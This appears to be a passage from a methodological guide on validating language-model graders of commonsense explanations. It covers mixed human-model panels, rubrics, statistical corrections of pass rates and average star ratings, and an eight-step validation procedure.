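A panel can include both people and models. Brassard and colleagues tested a model as an extra vote in groups of one to four of ACORN's human raters. The table shows how much adding a model changed the correlation between the group's majority vote and the label from all five people.

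| Human raters | Best effect of adding a model |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.016 |
| 2 | +0.019, to 0.83 |
| 3 | slightly negative |
| 4 | +0.004, to about 0.91 |

Two people and a model still fell short of three people, who reached 0.89.

ACORN breaks ties in favour of the better label, which probably explains part of this pattern. When two people disagree about whether an explanation is well written, the rule makes the label "yes". Adding a model's vote breaks the tie, so an informed choice replaces an arbitrary one. Three people can't tie on a yes/no question, but adding a model makes a tie possible. If two people vote "no" and the third votes "yes", a "yes" from the model ties the vote and changes the label to "yes". A "no" from the model can't change a "yes" label, because a tie still counts as "yes", so the model can only make the result more lenient.

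Averaging the ratings, with a smaller weight for the model's, would avoid this problem. For the final evaluation of a few hundred explanations, though, it is better to pay a third human rater, since 100 more ratings cost $25 at ACORN's rate of pay.

### Better rubrics and trained graders

Nagl's review concludes that task-specific rubrics improve agreement between model graders and people on legal answers more than anything else does. This fits the evidence that reference answers helped most on questions the grader couldn't answer itself. With either a rubric or a reference answer, the grader no longer has to work out what a good answer contains.

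The studies in the review measured agreement against different standards, and few reported how well the human graders agreed with each other. Nagl also found no test of whether graders give credit for a defensible solution that the rubric doesn't list. This gap matters more for commonsense explanations, so a team writing a rubric for them should test it on a few sound explanations it doesn't list.

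A more expensive option is to train the grader. Liao and colleagues found that further training made a model's verdicts on single rules more consistent with its verdicts on whole sets, as did rewriting the rules more clearly. Asking the model to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

A model trained on human ratings also learns the standards of the people who gave them. If the ratings all came from one lenient panel, the model could grade every answer leniently too. But a team that trains an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so no provider can change it during a project.

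### Correcting the average instead of each grade

Developers often need to know only what share of a model's explanations are good, or how many stars they get on average. These figures can be corrected even when many individual grades are wrong.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good explanations and rejects 60% of bad ones. If 60 out of 100 explanations are good, the grader accepts 54 of them and also 16 of the 40 bad ones, so it passes 70% in total. The correction works backwards from that 70%:

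p = (q + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

Here q is the share of explanations the grader passes, s is the share of good explanations it passes, r is the share of bad ones it rejects, and p is the corrected pass rate. In the example, p = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

The two error rates come from a human-rated sample, so they are uncertain too. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

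[q(1 − q) / N + p² × s(1 − s) / n₁ + (1 − p)² × r(1 − r) / n₀] / (s + r − 1)²

where N is the number of explanations with only a model's grade, n₁ is the number of good explanations in the human sample and n₀ is the number of bad ones. With 1,000 graded explanations and a human sample of 60 good and 40 bad ones, the 95% confidence interval is 60% ± 16 points.

That estimate is less precise than one based on the human ratings alone. If the 100 human-rated explanations are a random sample, the share of good ones among them gives 60% ± 10 points. The correction becomes useful when a team has a large set of human-rated explanations that it can reuse for every new model. With 500 good and 500 bad ones, the interval shrinks to ± 7 points, and the team needs no new human ratings for the next model.

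A grader's measured error rates can be safely reused for a new model only if they stay the same. Suppose the new model makes subtler mistakes, so that the grader rejects only 40% of its bad explanations instead of 60%. If 60% of the model's explanations are good, the grader will pass 78%. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 76% good explanations, which makes the model seem much better than it is.

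The formula also fails for a poor grader. If a grader guesses, s + r = 1 and the denominator is zero. When s + r is close to 1, a small error in s or r changes the result greatly.

Modelling each grader's error rates can work very well when the graders are reasonably good. AICET did this using five human-rated datasets and reduced the largest error to 1.2%, less than half the error of the best vote by all 14 models.

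*Prediction-powered inference* is an alternative that also works for stars. It starts with the grader's average over all the explanations and adds the average difference between people and the grader on a random sample:

estimate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ)

The first sum covers the N explanations that only the grader has rated. The second covers the n explanations that people have also rated, where h is the human rating and g is the grader's. For an average, this is the same as calibrating with a constant offset, but it also provides an interval. If the two sets don't overlap, the variance of the estimate is the variance of g divided by N, plus the variance of h − g divided by n.

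The gain depends on how closely the grader's ratings follow people's. Suppose both sets of star ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, people rate 100 explanations, and the grader rates another 5,000.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation between grader and people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human ratings | – | ± 0.255 stars |
| Human ratings and grader | 0.54 | ± 0.247 stars |
| Human ratings and grader | 0.76 | ± 0.180 stars |

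GPT-4o's correlation for ACORN as a whole is 0.76, and a grader at that level narrows the interval about as much as 100 additional human ratings would. At 0.54, the rough estimate for explanations from a single source, the grader barely narrows it. Below about 0.5, the grader would widen the interval, although refined versions of the method avoid this by giving a weak grader less weight.

Developers usually compare explanations from one or two similar models, so the lower correlation is more realistic for them. The correction still prevents a biased average, but it saves few human ratings.

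### A short validation procedure

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing graders, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google advises teams to grade the same output several times, compare the grades with expert ratings using a chance-corrected measure, and use several graders, including a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models.

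The advice on repetition and human ratings fits the evidence. Google also suggests that comparing two models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. This works only if the models don't share the same error, and a drop in their agreement doesn't show which one has changed. The following procedure therefore relies more on an anchor set than on this comparison.

1. **Collect human ratings.** Three people rate about 200 randomly chosen explanations, using the same rubric as the grader. The team keeps every individual rating and rewrites any criterion on which people hardly agree.
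2. **Add known failures.** Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide on another of Google's sites, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples, with obvious and subtle failures among them. Its sample set has 20 failures, which is enough only for a rough check. A grader that catches 16 of 20 might catch anywhere between 58% and 92% in the long run. For explanations, the failures should include padding, false statements and good arguments for wrong answers.
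3. **Choose on one half and test on the other.** The team uses 100 of the random explanations to pick the model, the prompt and any adjustment, and the other 100 only for the final test.
4. **Repeat the grading.** Three runs show how much the grades vary. Google takes large swings as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, but explanations that are close to the border between two grades can also cause them. The runs are cheap. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, so 300 calls at that price would cost just over a dollar.
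5. **Measure each criterion separately.** The team calculates both chance-corrected agreement and mean bias.
6. **Match the remedy to the error.** Constant strictness calls for an offset, halo for separate calls, and random variation for repeated runs. If the grader ranks explanations badly, the team needs a better rubric, reference answers or another model.
7. **Report a corrected average with its interval.** People should still make any decision that affects an individual. For exams that count, Nagl wants an examiner to read every script.
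8. **Save the anchor grades, the prompt and the exact model version.** The team regrades at least 20 anchor explanations on a fixed schedule and after every change, or about 100 if a small shift would matter.
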